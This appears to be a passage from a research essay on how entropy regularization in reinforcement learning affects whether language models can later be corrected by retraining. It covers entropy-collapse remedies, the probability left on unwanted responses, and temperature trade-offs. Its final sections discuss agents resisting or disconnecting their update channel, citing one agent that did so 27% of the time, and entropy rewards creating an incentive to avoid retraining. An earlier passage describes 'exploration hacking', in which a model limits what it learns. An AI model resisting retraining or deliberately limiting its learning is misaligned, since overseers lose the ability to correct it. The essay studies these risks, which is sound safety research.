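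More selective methods have done better. Cui and colleagues limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. In the results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. It raised average scores from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. PPO and GRPO also limit, or "clip", how far each update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Jin and colleagues prevented collapse just by loosening the limit on increases from 0.2 to 0.28.

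A method that improves test scores may still do little to make a model easier to correct. Shen's remedy applies the entropy bonus only to tokens that are already fairly likely. This avoids encouraging nonsense, but it also does nothing to raise the probability of a safe response that the model almost never produces.

Raising the sampling temperature during training is even less reliable. *STARE* (2026) reports that a higher temperature only delays the collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that it sped up the collapse when a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), researchers raised one model's temperature until its entropy matched that of a model that solved more tasks, but the first model still solved no additional tasks in 16 attempts.

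If entropy has already collapsed, developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this when entropy keeps falling and rewards stop improving, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus. The same approach is sensible for safety training, if developers keep the earlier copies.

Total entropy is a poor guide to whether any of these remedies has worked. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* and found that higher-entropy methods were not consistently more accurate. Models were also more random in failed responses than in successful ones. To keep a model correctable, developers should instead estimate how likely it is to give the specific response they might later need to reinforce.

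*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a model could limit what it learns in training by limiting what it explores. There is no known test of whether entropy bonuses counter this.

### What correction leaves behind

Entropy regularization also keeps a correction from being complete. Suppose that after retraining, the desired response is worth Δ more than the unwanted one. By the two-action softmax formula, the unwanted response still has a probability of about exp(−Δ/τ) when Δ is several times the temperature τ. Mei and colleagues prove that entropy makes training converge faster, but to the softmax policy instead of the best one, so more training at the same temperature doesn't remove the remaining probability.

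Without the entropy term, the probability left on unwanted responses keeps shrinking. In the earlier example with two responses, it falls from 50% to 0.67% in about 80 steps and to 0.005% in about 10,000. With τ = 0.2, it never falls below 0.67%.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the error from entropy regularization also shrinks exponentially in 1/τ when an agent makes a long series of decisions. The paper gives a nearly matching lower bound, so its upper bound on the error can't be improved much.

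The residue is useful if the correction turns out to be a mistake, because developers can then reinforce the old response again. For Δ = 1:

| Temperature | Unwanted responses per million | Chance that the old response appears in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 45 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 6,693 | over 99.99% |

The developer can't get both a low failure rate and easy reversal from the same policy, but can train at τ = 0.1 and then sample at a temperature of 0.5 in deployment. For a single choice, this reduces unwanted responses from 45 to 0.002 per million, and the developer can still retrain from the more random policy. The reduction could be smaller for responses of many tokens. Mei and colleagues suggest turning off the entropy term after a first stage of training, which removes the remaining unwanted responses but makes the next correction harder.

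### When good behavior is easy to lose

A faulty reward can easily damage a policy that developers can easily improve, because low entropy makes good behavior harder to change as well as bad. Suppose a model stops on request 99.9% of the time, and later training accidentally rewards it for carrying on. By the first table, it would be carrying on half the time after about 510 steps. If it had initially carried on only once in a million requests, this would take about 500,000 steps.

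The clearest example of a sudden loss comes from mathematics. Yu, Li and Wu trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy. The model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so it rarely gave a final answer. Because nearly every response failed, training had almost no signal to recover from. The run shows that a model can lose a skill quickly and then be very hard to retrain, but it is only one run and doesn't show that Clip-Cov caused the failure.

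### Being easy to change and accepting change

These experiments measure how well training changes a model that has no way to block the training, so they can't show whether the model would block it if it could. A model with no entropy might never interfere with retraining, yet policy gradients could hardly change it. Another model might learn quickly from every update but disconnect the update channel whenever it can.

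Randomness can make an agent more likely to interfere with its further training. For example, a softmax agent under Hudson's corrigibility transformation unplugged its update channel 27% of the time. The same randomness would help developers retrain the agent when the channel stayed connected.

An entropy reward could also give an agent a reason to resist retraining. The agent described earlier, which has no task, expects 13.9 in future entropy rewards. It would lose all of that if retraining made it take the same action at every step. If it could foresee this and had a way to prevent it, it would have the same incentive to avoid retraining as to avoid being switched off.
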